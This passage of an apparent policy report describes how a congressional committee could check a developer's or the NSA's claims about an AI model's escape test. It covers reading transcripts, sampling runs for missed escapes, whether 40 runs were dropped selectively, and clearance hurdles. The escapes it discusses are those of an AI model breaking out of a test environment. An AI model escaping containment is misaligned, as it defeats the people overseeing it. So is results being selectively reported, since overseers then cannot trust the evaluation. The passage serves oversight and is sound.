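Reading is manageable in this case, because two specialists working full time could get through the logs they need in a little over three weeks. If each transcript is 50,000 tokens long and takes about two and a half hours to read, the 40 excluded runs would take 100 hours. The specialists should also read a random 60 of the other 300, in case the company's scoring missed some escapes, which would take another 150 hours. Even if they find no escapes in those 60, the escape rate among the 300 could be as high as about 5 percent, so an AI model from a different developer should search the remaining 240.

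The specialists also need to know when the company decided to exclude the 40 runs. If it found the broken lock before looking at the results and excluded every affected run, its explanation is believable. If it kept the affected runs where the model failed to escape and dropped those where the model succeeded, the employee is right to complain.

The specialists may not need access to the model. If they can't settle the question from the logs, the company could repair the test environment and repeat the 40 runs on its own computers while one specialist watches. That specialist should first confirm that the company is using the same weights.

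The FRONTIER Act would help only indirectly. If the company were large enough, the committee could ask the under secretary to order a special assessment, but the verifier who carried it out might be the same one that had missed the problem. The committee would then have to ask the department for the full report.

#### If the government holds the logs

The task is much harder if the NSA ran the test and classified the logs as SCI. At the average pace for contractors, a specialist who applied for a Top Secret clearance on February 1 would get a decision on October 2 and might then have to wait for SCI approval. A specialist from a roster who already had both the clearance and SCI approval could start as soon as the NSA agreed and completed the read-in. If the NSA had 14 days to respond, the committee would know by February 15 whether it had agreed.

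If the NSA refused the committee's first specialist, the committee could propose someone else while that specialist appealed. It could also ask one of the Energy Department's laboratories to check the logs. It should avoid the NSA-sponsored center, because the company might argue in its defense that the NSA set up the test badly.

None of these reforms exists yet, so the committee would probably have to send a cleared member of its own staff. An uncleared specialist could prepare the staffer to ask how many runs the NSA started, how many it counted, who decided to exclude the others, and whether they had already seen the results. An aide who has never trained a model could check the answers against the list of runs in an afternoon, but would need a specialist to judge whether the lock was really broken.
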